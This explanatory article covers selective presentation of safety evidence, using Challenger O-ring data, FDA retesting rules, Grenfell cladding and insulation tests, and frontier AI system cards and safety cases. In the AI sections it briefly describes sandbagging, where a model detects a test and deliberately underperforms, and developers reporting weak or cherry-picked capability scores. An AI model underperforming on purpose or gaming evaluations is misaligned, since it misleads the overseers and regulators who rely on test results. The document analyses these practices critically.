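# Selective presentation of evidence in engineering safety standards and AI safety cases

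## What selective presentation of safety evidence is

Selective presentation of safety evidence is the practice of deciding which test results to show, or how to show them, according to whether they favour the conclusion that something is safe. The overall picture may mislead even if each statement is true. This matters wherever people rely on a safety claim but cannot run the tests themselves, as is the case for nearly everyone who buys a fire door, takes a pill or uses an AI model. These people see a test record, which is the set of results offered to support the claim. The full testing history includes every test that anyone ran on the product for that purpose, including failed, abandoned and repeated ones. Whoever compiles the record decides how much of that history to include.

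### How a safety claim comes about in engineering

British construction products are a good example because a government-commissioned review mapped the whole system after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London. The review, *Testing for a Safer Future* (Morrell and Day, 2023), describes the system as it stood in December 2021. The process starts with a standard, a technical document that manufacturers, users and regulators agree on, typically after two or three years of work. For a regulated product, the standard lists the characteristics that matter, such as behaviour in fire, and sets the test method. A laboratory then tests a sample. Depending on the standard, the result is a pass or fail against a safety threshold, a measured value, or a class within a range. For products under stricter control, a certification body, which certifies conformity to the standard, also inspects the factory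 and issues a certificate. Finally, the manufacturer writes a Declaration of Performance, which accompanies the product to the people who design and build with it.

The manufacturer alone is responsible for that declaration. A certification body that notices an error in it must tell the manufacturer but, as far as Morrell and Day could establish, does not have to tell anyone else. The manufacturer may also write "No Performance Determined" for a characteristic, and usually the only condition is that it declares performance for at least one other. Since a 2014 EU amendment, it has not had to list every test report, because lawmakers thought such a list would be burdensome and add no value for users. So a builder who reads the declaration learns little about the testing history, which the rules were never designed to disclose.

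Manufacturers pay for testing and certification, and some certification bodies also sell them consultancy or voluntary certification. Morrell and Day met considerable suspicion that these payments influence judgement, though they reported this as a perception, not a finding. Their more important argument is that the United Kingdom's regulatory system tests products only for conformity to a standard, not for safety, so a certificate shows conformity, and safety follows only if the standard is good. About two-thirds of construction products fell outside the regulations.

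### How it comes about in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, follow a chain that looks similar. They run evaluations, which are tests that measure, for instance, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They compare the scores with capability thresholds, the levels above which the company's own safety framework calls for extra safeguards. Then they publish a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The system card developed from the "model card", which researchers at Google proposed in 2019, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

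Unlike a maker of insulation, who works to a standard that other people helped to write, an AI developer largely chooses the test, the threshold and how to report the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability tests and proposed one for chemistry and biology. They also describe in-house teams and outside evaluators running and reviewing the tests under intense time pressure, because the model card has to appear alongside a commercial release. Customers, governments and outside researchers then read the card, mostly without access to the underlying runs.

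Legislators have begun to prescribe some of what developers must disclose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They can include these summaries in a system card. A developer that removes a passage from the public version must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, keep a detailed description of their evaluations for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where the risks call for one. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with EU law in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's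 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

In both engineering safety standards and AI safety cases, the public gets a summary, and someone has to decide what goes into it. Selective presentation can still occur when outsiders assess the evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer who controls publication can withhold an assessor's adverse findings until the public learns only that a review took place.

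The most ambitious of these documents is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The developer writes the safety case, and a reviewer, ideally an independent one, examines it. A board or regulator then makes the decision, presuming the system unsafe until the argument persuades them. For models of that time, the same 2024 paper sketches an "inability argument", in which the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because tests put it below certain red lines.

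An author who has to argue for a conclusion will naturally gather evidence that supports it. Safety engineers call the bad outcome "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases could become this kind of exercise. Much of the work on these cases consists of looking for faults in the finished model. Aerospace engineers also cite the design decisions they made during development, and would not call an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in testing.

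### The main forms

Selection can enter at any point between choosing the specimen and laying out the final page.

| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Leaving out failed runs | Two of five fire doors burn through early, and the brochure gives the times for the other three. |
| Testing an untypical specimen | A firm glues one panel by hand for the laboratory and sells panels glued by machine. |
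| Applying a result to a product nobody tested | A maker tests its 12 mm board and prints the same rating on its 9 mm board. |
| Repeating until a pass | A helmet cracks at two laboratories and holds at a third, and the buyer receives the third report. |
| Choosing the measure or test setting afterwards | A developer tries four prompts in a test of hacking skill and publishes the lowest of the four scores. |
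| Burying a limitation | A wall carries a 60-minute fire rating, and page 94 of the report restricts it to walls without sockets. |

A hand-finished specimen is known in the trade as a "golden sample" or a "lab queen". Morrell and Day concede that an outsider can hardly check for one when only a prototype is available to test. The nicknames show only that people worry about the practice. In a close AI counterpart, a developer reports results only for the model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be once users bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues list this among known reporting practices. The European code tries to prevent it through its definition of "model", which in risk assessment generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

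Applying a test result to an untested product can be legitimate. Fire tests are expensive, and a European standard lets manufacturers carry a result over to variants of the same product under defined rules, supplemented by the agreed opinion of recognised experts. The practice becomes a problem when someone extends a result beyond those rules. The temptation to do this with AI models arises because the models keep changing. A developer saves many checkpoints, which are versions of the model during and after training, and a score for one of them may not hold for the version on sale. The STREAM standard therefore calls for developers to report the exact version tested.

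Repeated testing is best documented in medicine, where inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found firms that tested a drug sample until it passed and then disregarded the failures. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" in its guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The same guidance shows how the choice of measure can hide a failure. If a drug must contain 90 to 110 percent of its labelled strength and three tests give 80, 85 and 105, the average of 90 passes, even though two of the three tests failed and the spread suggests that none of them is reliable.

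### Neighbouring practices

Selective presentation needs no false entries, so a reader who checks every number against the laboratory's files will find them all correct. Fabrication differs because somebody reports a result that no test produced.

Designing a product to behave differently under test is distinct from selectively presenting the results. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the emissions test and made them run cleaner during it. The measurements were real, but even a complete record of them would have been misleading. An AI developer could do something similar, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) raises the possibility of deliberately training a model to underperform in capability tests. McCaslin and colleagues group Volkswagen with the tobacco industry and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller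 Vioxx for five years, as examples of "flawed or selectively presented evidence". That grouping does no harm in a warning to AI companies, but the problems need different remedies. Disclosure of every test would have exposed Merck's data but done little about cars designed to run cleaner during the test.

Selective presentation happens within a single record, and whoever compiles that record usually has a stake in the decision it supports. It differs from publication bias, which is the preference of journals for positive results. Publication bias distorts a whole literature even when each author has reported everything, and nobody compiles that literature on behalf of a product.

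### When leaving a result out is legitimate

Tests sometimes go wrong, as when an analyst spills a solution or an instrument drifts, and keeping every such reading would make the record worse. An exclusion is legitimate when the tester follows a rule set beforehand, applies it to passes and failures alike, and discloses what they excluded.

The FDA's non-binding guidance on chemical tests of drugs shows how to do this in practice. The laboratory sets the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and does not change it in response to the results. It may invalidate a reading only if it has observed and documented an event that can reasonably explain the reading, and even then it keeps the original data. If it finds no error, it has no scientific basis for preferring a later passing result, and it reports every result. In the guidance's example, a firm may release a batch despite an unexplained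 failure. The first reading of 89.5 percent is just below the limit, but seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1 percent, and a full investigation finds nothing wrong with production. The 89.5 percent result stays on file.

Equal treatment is the hardest of the three conditions, and the guidance meets it only in part. When an instrument proves faulty, the laboratory cannot use any data from the suspect period, including passing results. But the guidance requires an investigation only after a failing result, so an error that moves a bad batch into the permitted range does not trigger one, although the guidance does urge caution over borderline passes. A laboratory that looks for errors mainly in failing results will find them mainly there, and its record will be biased towards passing even if every exclusion is justified.

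Morrell and Day opposed publishing failures that occur during development. They argued that manufacturers have to test in order to improve a product, and that buyers learn little about the final version from a list of old failures. But they wanted the certification body to receive the whole history, including failed tests and the changes that followed.

### Intent

Selective presentation does not require dishonesty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can search and compare it. The paper compared published benchmark scores with the spread of scores that the models obtained under different plausible prompts. For most models, the published score was above the middle of the spread. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" and adds that it "need not be intentional". A developer may simply report the score from the prompt that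 worked best during development, which gives readers an inflated number even if nobody meant to mislead them.

Intent matters much more to lawyers. The Californian act in AGORA's collection forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is a sensible rule for penalties, but it means a system card can mislead its readers without anyone breaking this part of the law.

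### When a low score is the favourable result

The favourable result is the one that supports the claim of safety. For a fire door, that is a pass, and the manufacturer has to make at least one good door to get it. In a test for a dangerous AI capability, the favourable result is a low score, which anyone can get by testing badly.

The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through better prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* stresses that testers must work at the upper limit of a model's abilities or risk underestimating it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that developers may have an incentive to have their systems judged less capable, and that stronger elicitation tends to take more time and money.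 Both would favour weaker elicitation.

Reporting the best of ten attempts flatters a model on a coding benchmark, but it is the cautious choice in a weapons test, where a high score suggests danger and reporting a single attempt can make the model look safer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts "pass@5" scoring, where one success in five tries is enough, among the good practices it found in developers' reports. It also summarises the European code's requirement that signatories use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage.

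An AI model may also score low because it detects the test and holds back, a problem that doesn't arise with doors or drugs. Researchers call this sandbagging, and the European Commission's code includes it in its definition of deception. The developer has then selected nothing and may be as misled as everyone else. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests further training on the task as a check, but notes that this can also fail to reveal a hidden ability. It also recommends giving an independent reviewer the transcripts of individual runs along with the report on elicitation. The reviewer can tell from a transcript whether the model was stuck on the chemistry or the testers had given it only one try and a broken tool.

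## What a selected test record can and cannot prove

A passing test report supports a safety claim only if an unsafe product would have been less likely to get the same report. That depends on both the product and the rule for choosing what to report, so two identical reports can deserve very different amounts of trust.

### How the reporting rule changes the weight of a pass

Suppose a safe product passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. A maker tests once and publishes the result, whatever it is. A safe product is then three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.9 ÷ 0.3). Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio, and a reader who sees a pass should multiply their odds that the product is safe by it. A reader who started at even odds should now put the probability that the product is safe at 75 percent.

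A second maker tests five samples and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. A safe product fails all five tests with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so it yields a publishable pass with probability 0.99999. An unsafe product fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, so it yields a publishable pass with probability 0.832. The ratio of these two pass probabilities is about 1.2 to 1, so the reader who started at 50 percent should move to about 55. If the maker keeps testing until a sample passes, every product eventually gets its pass, and the report gives the reader no evidence about whether the product is safe.

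If the record includes the failures, even one failure before the pass makes it evidence against safety. The sequence "fail, then pass" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a safe product and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for an unsafe one, which favours the unsafe product by 7 to 3. One pass and four failures favour it by about 800 to 1. A reviewer who sees the whole sequence doesn't need to know whether the maker planned five tests or stopped at the first pass, because the sequence is equally probable under either plan. This is a good reason to give a reviewer the full testing history, as Morrell and Day wanted for certification bodies.

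Most readers don't know which rule a maker followed. If half of all makers test once and the other half publish the best of five results, a published pass favours safety by about 1.7 to 1. A pass from a maker who tested once would favour safety by 3 to 1 if readers knew that, but they can't distinguish it from a competitor's best of five, so they can count it as only 1.7 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous-capability test, with a low score in place of the pass. A developer who tries five test settings and reports the lowest score is in the same position as the second maker, as is one who enters several private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and keeps the best. The example exaggerates the effect by treating the five tries as independent, when five doors from the same production line would share most of their faults. The harm from selection comes from variation between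 tests, so if all five doors were bound to give the same result, choosing among them would do no harm and the ratio would stay at 3 to 1.

### How much a clean series proves

Many safety claims rest on an absence of failures. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses a period without failure as an example of good news about a system whose failure rate is unknown. Whatever readers believed beforehand, they should lower their estimate of the failure rate after learning of such a period.

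If a product fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A product with a 5 percent failure rate would pass 59 trials in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048, which is less than one time in twenty. This is what it means to say that 59 clean trials, the minimum needed, put the failure rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so a claim of less than one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials.

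Now suppose that the maker ran five series of 59 trials and shows only the best. If the product fails 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one series has no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵, or 22 percent. A reader who still believes the 5 percent bound is accepting more than four times the risk of error they think they are. To get back to 95 percent confidence, the reader would have to raise the bound to about 7.5 percent, the failure rate at which the best of five series would have no failures only 5 percent of the time. Alternatively, the maker could restore the 5 percent bound by lengthening each series to 90 trials.

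The loss of 2.5 percentage points, which may seem tolerable, depends on the reader knowing that there were five series. A maker who restarts the count after every failure will eventually reach 59 consecutive clean trials. At a failure rate of 5 percent, this takes about 390 trials on average, and the final 59 give no valid bound on the failure rate.

Disclosure can also help the maker. If each of the four hidden series contained a single failure, the full history would be 4 failures in 295 trials, which puts the failure rate below about 3 percent, a better result than the clean series could support even if honestly obtained. If each hidden series contained six failures, the upper limit would be about 11 percent, but the clean series would look the same.

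### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before, managers and engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had held a three-hour teleconference about the weather. The forecast for launch was 31°F, far colder than on any previous flight, and some engineers feared that cold rubber would not seal in time.

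The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the managers had looked at temperature only for flights on which the O-rings had suffered "thermal distress", meaning erosion, excessive heating or blow-by (hot gas getting past a ring). These flights showed no obvious pattern, with distress at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. When the Commission added the flights without distress, it was clear that distress was more common at lower temperatures.

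| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with distress | All flights |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 20 |

The managers had in effect been comparing the 4 damaged cold-weather flights with the 3 damaged warm-weather flights, but risk cannot be judged from those counts without the total number of flights in each group. If the shuttle had flown forty times in the cold and three times in the warm, the same seven damaged flights would have made warm weather look dangerous.

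Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, re-analysed the shuttle flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), whose introduction Cherry reprints as teaching material in *Challenger*. Their chart of only the flights with ring damage shows a rough U. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings, but the warmest had two, more than the flights in between. The statisticians explain that people left out the undamaged flights because they felt that a flight with no incidents could contribute no information about temperature. Using all the flights with data, they found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and would have been at least 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

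The Commission's table needs a small correction. A Stanford University teaching note explains that NASA could inspect the boosters from only 23 of the 24 earlier flights, because the hardware from one was lost at sea. All four cold flights showed damage, so the uninspected flight must be one of the twenty warm ones, and the Commission evidently counted it as undamaged. The warm figure should be 3 damaged flights out of 19, which hardly changes the conclusion. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after the results were known.

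#### Objections to reading the chart in hindsight

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that the Thiokol engineers had the evidence but failed to show it. He thought a single scatterplot of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. Robison, Hoeker, Young and Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, object in a 2002 paper that the engineers could not have drawn this plot because they had calculated joint temperatures for only two earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had requested launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received none of it.

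They also say that Tufte should not have scored total damage to the rings, because the engineers were worried about blow-by, which meant that a ring had not sealed at all. And they accuse him of mixing air temperatures with joint temperatures on one axis. That may be a flaw in Tufte's chart, but it does not justify the launch decision. The Commission also counted launches by air temperature, in a passage that the Los Angeles Times (1986) printed. Four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above showed distress, as did every colder launch.

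The other evidence available that night was more mixed than the completed chart suggests. Four ground test firings with joints at 47°F to 50°F had gone well, and Robison and his co-authors argue that such firings strained the joints more than a flight did. But in a bench test, when an engineer pulled two metal plates slightly apart, an O-ring between them lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. NASA had also raised the pressure at which it checked the joints for leaks, and a Carnegie Mellon University course page notes that this may have caused more failures. Counting flights by temperature alone cannot separate the effect of the higher pressure from the effect of cold.

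If Boisjoly's account is right, the engineers had temperatures for only two of the seven flights, so the seven-point chart that Dalal and his co-authors describe can hardly have been in front of everyone on the call. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his claim is specific, and it makes the selection more severe, because the engineers were comparing only two flights, both of which had blow-by. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the booster project, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had found the data inconclusive because the next-worst blow-by in that kind of joint had come at about the highest launch temperature.

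This could happen without anyone hiding a flight. The engineers rightly recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature they had experience of, but Thiokol's managers gave way after NASA asked for a reassessment. Robison and his co-authors think that the burden of proof had shifted, so that the engineers had to show the launch would fail. Under that burden, every missing data point favours launching. NASA's culture cannot have helped either. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

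The reports that went up the hierarchy are harder to excuse. The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA had minimised the joint problems in management briefings. After the second shuttle flight, engineers found the worst erosion ever seen on a primary O-ring in that type of joint, but it was not reported at the next top-level readiness review. Five days before Challenger flew, somebody marked the O-ring problem as closed in NASA's tracking system. Two managers testified that this was an error, but as a result the problem did not appear as an open constraint on the launch. The people who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring history or Thiokol's first recommendation, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had.

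### Why bad results can stay hidden

Economists have argued that selective presentation should defeat itself through a process they call unravelling. The argument goes back to Milgrom and to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Suppose five makers sell fire doors that last 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes, and each knows its own result and can publish it or stay silent. If all stay silent, buyers expect the average, 40 minutes, so the makers of the 50- and 60-minute doors have reason to publish. Buyers then expect 30 minutes from a silent maker, the average of the remaining three, so the maker of the 40-minute door publishes too. The average of the last two is 25, so the maker of the 30-minute door also publishes. Only the 20-minute door is left, and buyers can infer its result from its maker's silence.

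The argument depends on several premises. Milgrom's salesman may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them. Communication costs nothing, and the buyer can detect any withholding. The salesman earns more when the buyer buys more, so the buyer knows which way he is biased. Finally, the buyer must reason sceptically, and the salesman must expect this.

The premise that buyers can detect withholding is the one that most often fails in safety testing. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye, considers a manager who may or may not have information to disclose. Suppose that only half of the door makers have tested their doors, and buyers cannot tell which half. Untested makers have nothing to publish, so the silent group includes some good doors, and the tested makers with 20- and 30-minute doors can hide among them. Buyers who reason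 correctly will expect about 36 minutes from a silent maker, so makers of both doors gain by withholding their results. If nine in ten makers have tested, buyers will expect only about 27 minutes from a silent maker, so the maker of the 30-minute door will publish and only the 20-minute result will stay hidden.

In both versions of the example, good news is disclosed and the worst news is not. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* similarly finds that full truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium once the reader is unsure what the sender knows.

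Selective publication is harder to detect when a maker repeats a test. A suspicious buyer can notice that a maker has published no result and ask why. But if the maker runs five tests and publishes only one pass, nothing in the published record suggests that the other four exist. Statistical methods can sometimes reveal that results are missing, but they usually need many published results.

Missing information may also have an innocent explanation. A manufacturer may write "No Performance Determined" on a declaration because the characteristic doesn't matter for that product. A developer may leave details out of a biological-weapons evaluation to keep them from people who would use them. These are good reasons, but anyone with a worse reason can claim them too. California requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, which lets readers know that something is missing, but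 this doesn't help when the developer never mentions a test.

The premise about misreporting is more plausible, since laboratories and courts do punish false entries. But it guarantees only that a published figure is true, and a buyer can learn little about the product on sale from a true figure for a hand-finished sample. With AI models, readers may also be unsure whether a developer wants a high score or a low one. A high score in a test of hacking skill is unwelcome in a safety case but appeals to some customers, so a reader who doesn't know which audience the developer had in mind cannot easily guess whether an omitted score was high or low.

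Unravelling requires readers to treat silence as a bad sign, and in laboratory experiments people often do this too little. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models an extreme case, a reader who averages whatever evidence they see as though nobody had selected it. The paper cites a more hopeful result from Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), who model a trial with an equally naive jury. Both sides pay to produce evidence, their biases cancel out, and the jury reaches the decision it would have made with full information. A safety claim seldom faces an opponent with the same access to the product and the same money for tests, so a naive reader usually sees only one side's evidence.

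### When selection can help the reader

A reader who knows exactly how somebody selected the results may learn more from them than from a random sample of the same size. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove this in *Strategic Sample Selection* and work out when it holds. In their model, an evaluator sees n results and judges an underlying quality, such as a candidate's ability or the effect of a treatment. They compare a random sample of n results with a selected one, in which somebody draws a larger number, k, and shows the evaluator the n highest. The evaluator knows k and takes it into account.

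How much a selected test record can prove depends on the distribution of the random error in the tests. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of five results will on average be 1.16 too high, but a reader who knows that five tests were run can subtract that. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.67, so the best of five is a better guide to quality than one random test. It is still a worse guide than the average of all five, which has a standard deviation of 0.45 and is the relevant benchmark for comparing selection with disclosure.

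Selection makes a result less informative when errors are exponential, where large lucky results are more common. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.21 for the best of five, and no correction for the average bias can remove the extra spread. The effect of selection depends on the upper tail of the errors. If very lucky results are rare enough, the highest results from repeated tests cluster closely together, and the evaluator can learn a good deal about the product from the top one, but if the tail is thick, the top result may be a fluke. One error distribution, the Gumbel, lies between these cases. With Gumbel errors, selection shifts every result upwards by the same amount and does not change what the evaluator can learn.

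For a single test with this kind of added noise, selection always helps if the logarithm of −log F is concave, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and always harms if it is convex. Di Tillio and colleagues also find that, as k grows without limit, the evaluator learns the true quality from a single selected result if the errors are normal, but if they are exponential, some uncertainty remains however many tests the other side has run.

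The result also applies to tests in which a low score is favourable, with the lower tail in place of the upper one. Favourable flukes can easily occur in capability tests, because a broken tool or a misread instruction can reduce an AI model's score to almost nothing, whatever the model is able to do. This makes selected capability scores weaker evidence. The five scores are also not random draws from the same distribution when a developer has deliberately used a different prompt for each.

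Showing only the results above a cut-off, which statisticians call truncation, is a different kind of selection from showing the best of k results. It is common where there is a safety threshold to meet. With normally distributed errors, truncation harms the evaluator, even though showing the best of k helps. This is because a mediocre product that barely passes once looks much like a good one when the reader never sees how often it failed. A maker who publishes every pass and no failures is closer to truncation than to showing the best of five.

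Subverted medical trials resemble the golden samples of product testing. A biased researcher who already knows which patients are doing well could give them the new treatment and leave the others as controls. In the model of Di Tillio and colleagues, an evaluator who expects this may learn more from the trial than from a properly randomised one, again depending on the errors. They also find cases in which the evaluator should refuse to look at the full record. If reading results takes a lot of effort and testing takes little, the evaluator can do better by demanding a single result and leaving the other side to search for its best one. This approach might appeal to a regulator with thousands of pages to review.

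All of this assumes that the reader anticipates the selection. The 2018 version of the paper extends the analysis to selection that is uncertain or unexpected, where the benefit can quickly disappear. With normal errors again, a reader who believes that the best of five tests was the only one has a typical error of 1.34, counting both bias and scatter, compared with 1 for a single unselected test and 0.67 for a reader who knew about the other four.

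## Inquiries into fire tests of cladding, insulation and cable barriers

Selective presentation of evidence does most harm to readers who do not expect it, and the people who chose cladding and insulation for British tower blocks had little reason to. They relied on certificates that gave a fire rating but little information about the tests behind it. The missing results came out only after the Grenfell Tower fire of 14 June 2017, which killed 72 people. For the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), investigators read the manufacturers' internal emails, contracts and draft certificates and questioned their staff. This allowed the investigators to compare what the companies published with what they knew.

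Government guidance treated cladding and insulation differently on buildings over 18 metres tall. Cladding panels needed either the British rating "Class 0" or the European Class B, on a scale that runs from A1 (best) to F. Insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", unless the builder used a complete wall design that had passed a large-scale fire test called BS 8414. That test covers one combination of panels, insulation, fire barriers and backing, and a pass does not apply to a different wall.

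### Arconic's cladding panels

The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower, made by Arconic's French subsidiary, were the main reason the fire spread so fast. Each panel consisted of 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin aluminium sheets. Fabricators either riveted such panels flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell, folded them into trays called cassettes and hung them on hidden rails.

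In December 2004 the French national building laboratory, CSTB, tested the panels in both riveted and cassette form. The riveted panels achieved Class B. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the specimen was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat. It reported that the result could not be used but gave an idea of how the product would behave in a fire. Arconic decided to claim Class B for both forms.

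Claude Wehrle, who worked in technical sales support, later said that his colleagues had thought the cassette result was a rogue one because cassettes have fewer exposed edges. The European test method allows for such outliers: the laboratory averages the results from three specimens and, if the average fails, may test two more and discard the highest and lowest of the five. According to Wehrle, Arconic had burned only one cassette specimen, so it had not completed the first round. It did not test another until 2011.

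| Main CSTB tests | Riveted panels | Cassettes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Class B | Stopped early, no class |
| 2010 (riveted) and 2011 (cassettes) | Class B | Stopped early, then Class E after a small-flame test |
| July 2013 | Class C | Stopped early, Class E |
| 2015, with a new black core | Class C | Class E |

Even the Class B rating for the riveted system is doubtful. Both tests that produced it had a 50 mm air gap behind the panel, although 20 mm was closer to normal practice. In 2016 Wehrle told colleagues that the company had got its first pass by "arranging" the system. The investigators could not find out what he meant, but they thought the 2004 specimen was more likely than not untypical of the product in use.

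To sell the panels in Britain, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body. On the application form, the BBA asked for all relevant data from the previous three years, which included the 2004 tests, and the contract required Arconic to disclose any test data it had. In May 2007 a BBA project manager asked for fire data on the standard polyethylene panel. Wehrle sent only the result for riveted panels and called it "the fire reaction certificate" for the product. In January 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that covered riveted panels and cassettes without distinguishing between them. The BBA also stated in the certificate that the panels could be regarded as Class 0, although Arconic had passed the British tests only with other products, including a fire-retardant version.

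In March 2010 Wehrle, of Arconic, wrote in an email that cassettes did not meet Class B and that this had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". In July 2011, after the second cassette test, he wrote in another email that despite their bad behaviour in fire "we can still work with national regulations who are not as restrictive". Four months later he told a customer in Spain, which already applied the European classes, that the cassettes were Class E. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that his only possible reason for telling the customer but not the BBA was to keep the information from the British market.

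At the end of January 2014 Arconic downgraded all its polyethylene panels to Class E, and Wehrle told the sales staff to stop using the Class B rating. That April Arconic's British sales representative sent the old certificate, without comment, to the contractor that later clad Grenfell Tower.

Arconic denies concealing anything. In a statement printed in The Construction Index's *Grenfell report* (2024), the company says that the panels were safe to use and legal to sell, and that its test reports were all publicly available. There is a little truth in the last claim, because CSTB published summaries online, and the European classes for these panels had appeared there by December 2014, three months before Arconic took the Grenfell order. But the laboratory kept the full reports confidential, and a British architect had no reason to look for results on a French laboratory's website. Arconic's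 president, Claude Schmidt, accepted in evidence that the 2004 cassette result would probably have remained secret without the fire.

### Kingspan's and Celotex's insulation

Kingspan's K15, a phenolic foam board, made up only about 5 percent of the insulation on the tower, and the company did not know it was there. The investigators examined it because they thought Kingspan's methods had encouraged others to behave unethically in selling insulation for tall buildings.

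In May 2005 a wall containing Kingspan's K15 foam met the criteria in a BS 8414 test. The foam had masonry behind it and non-combustible cement-based boards in front. The two Kingspan employees responsible for the test agreed that nobody would use such boards on a real building. They had chosen them to represent any non-combustible cladding, hoping the laboratory would write a report approving K15 for a whole range of walls. The laboratory wrote no such report, but Kingspan still told customers that K15 itself had passed and was suitable for use above 18 metres.

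By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a new version of the foam, with a different chemical composition and small holes in its foil facing. The maker of the foil had warned in July 2005 that the holes could let gases escape and burn. Small-scale tests reported in April 2008 showed that the new foam ignited sooner than the old one and gave off twice as much heat.

Between December 2007 and June 2008, Kingspan and its partners ran the large-scale test on four walls containing the new foam, and all four failed. In the first test, fire broke through the top barrier after 17 minutes, and the laboratory ended the test early because the building was in danger. Kingspan's project leader, Ivor Meredith, called it a "raging inferno". The second wall exceeded the temperature limits after about 16 minutes. In two of the tests, the foam kept burning for more than half an hour after the heat source had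 gone. Kingspan continued to sell the new foam, relying on the 2005 result, and did not withdraw the old reports until October 2020.

Two senior technical staff defended this by saying that BS 8414 tests a whole wall, so another component might have caused the failures. That is a reasonable explanation for one failed wall, but Kingspan had attributed its one pass entirely to the foam. If it had applied the same reasoning to the pass, it could not have advertised K15 as a product that had passed the test.

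A sister company, Kingspan Off-Site, had co-sponsored two of the failed tests and asked whether such long burning was normal. The technical staff expressed surprise and mentioned Kingspan's earlier success, without saying that it was with a different foam. They suggested that details of the test rig might have been the cause. The technical manager, Philip Heath, then told a colleague, "I'm spinning so much I'm dizzy". If a company in the same group could not get the testing history by asking, an ordinary customer was unlikely to get it.

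Kingspan also claimed Class 0 for K15, based partly on tests of the foil alone, fixed to a non-combustible board. The company argues that the guidance allowed this because it referred to the surface of a composite product. An outside fire consultant had told Kingspan that the wording could be read that way, but advised it to test the complete board before making any claim.

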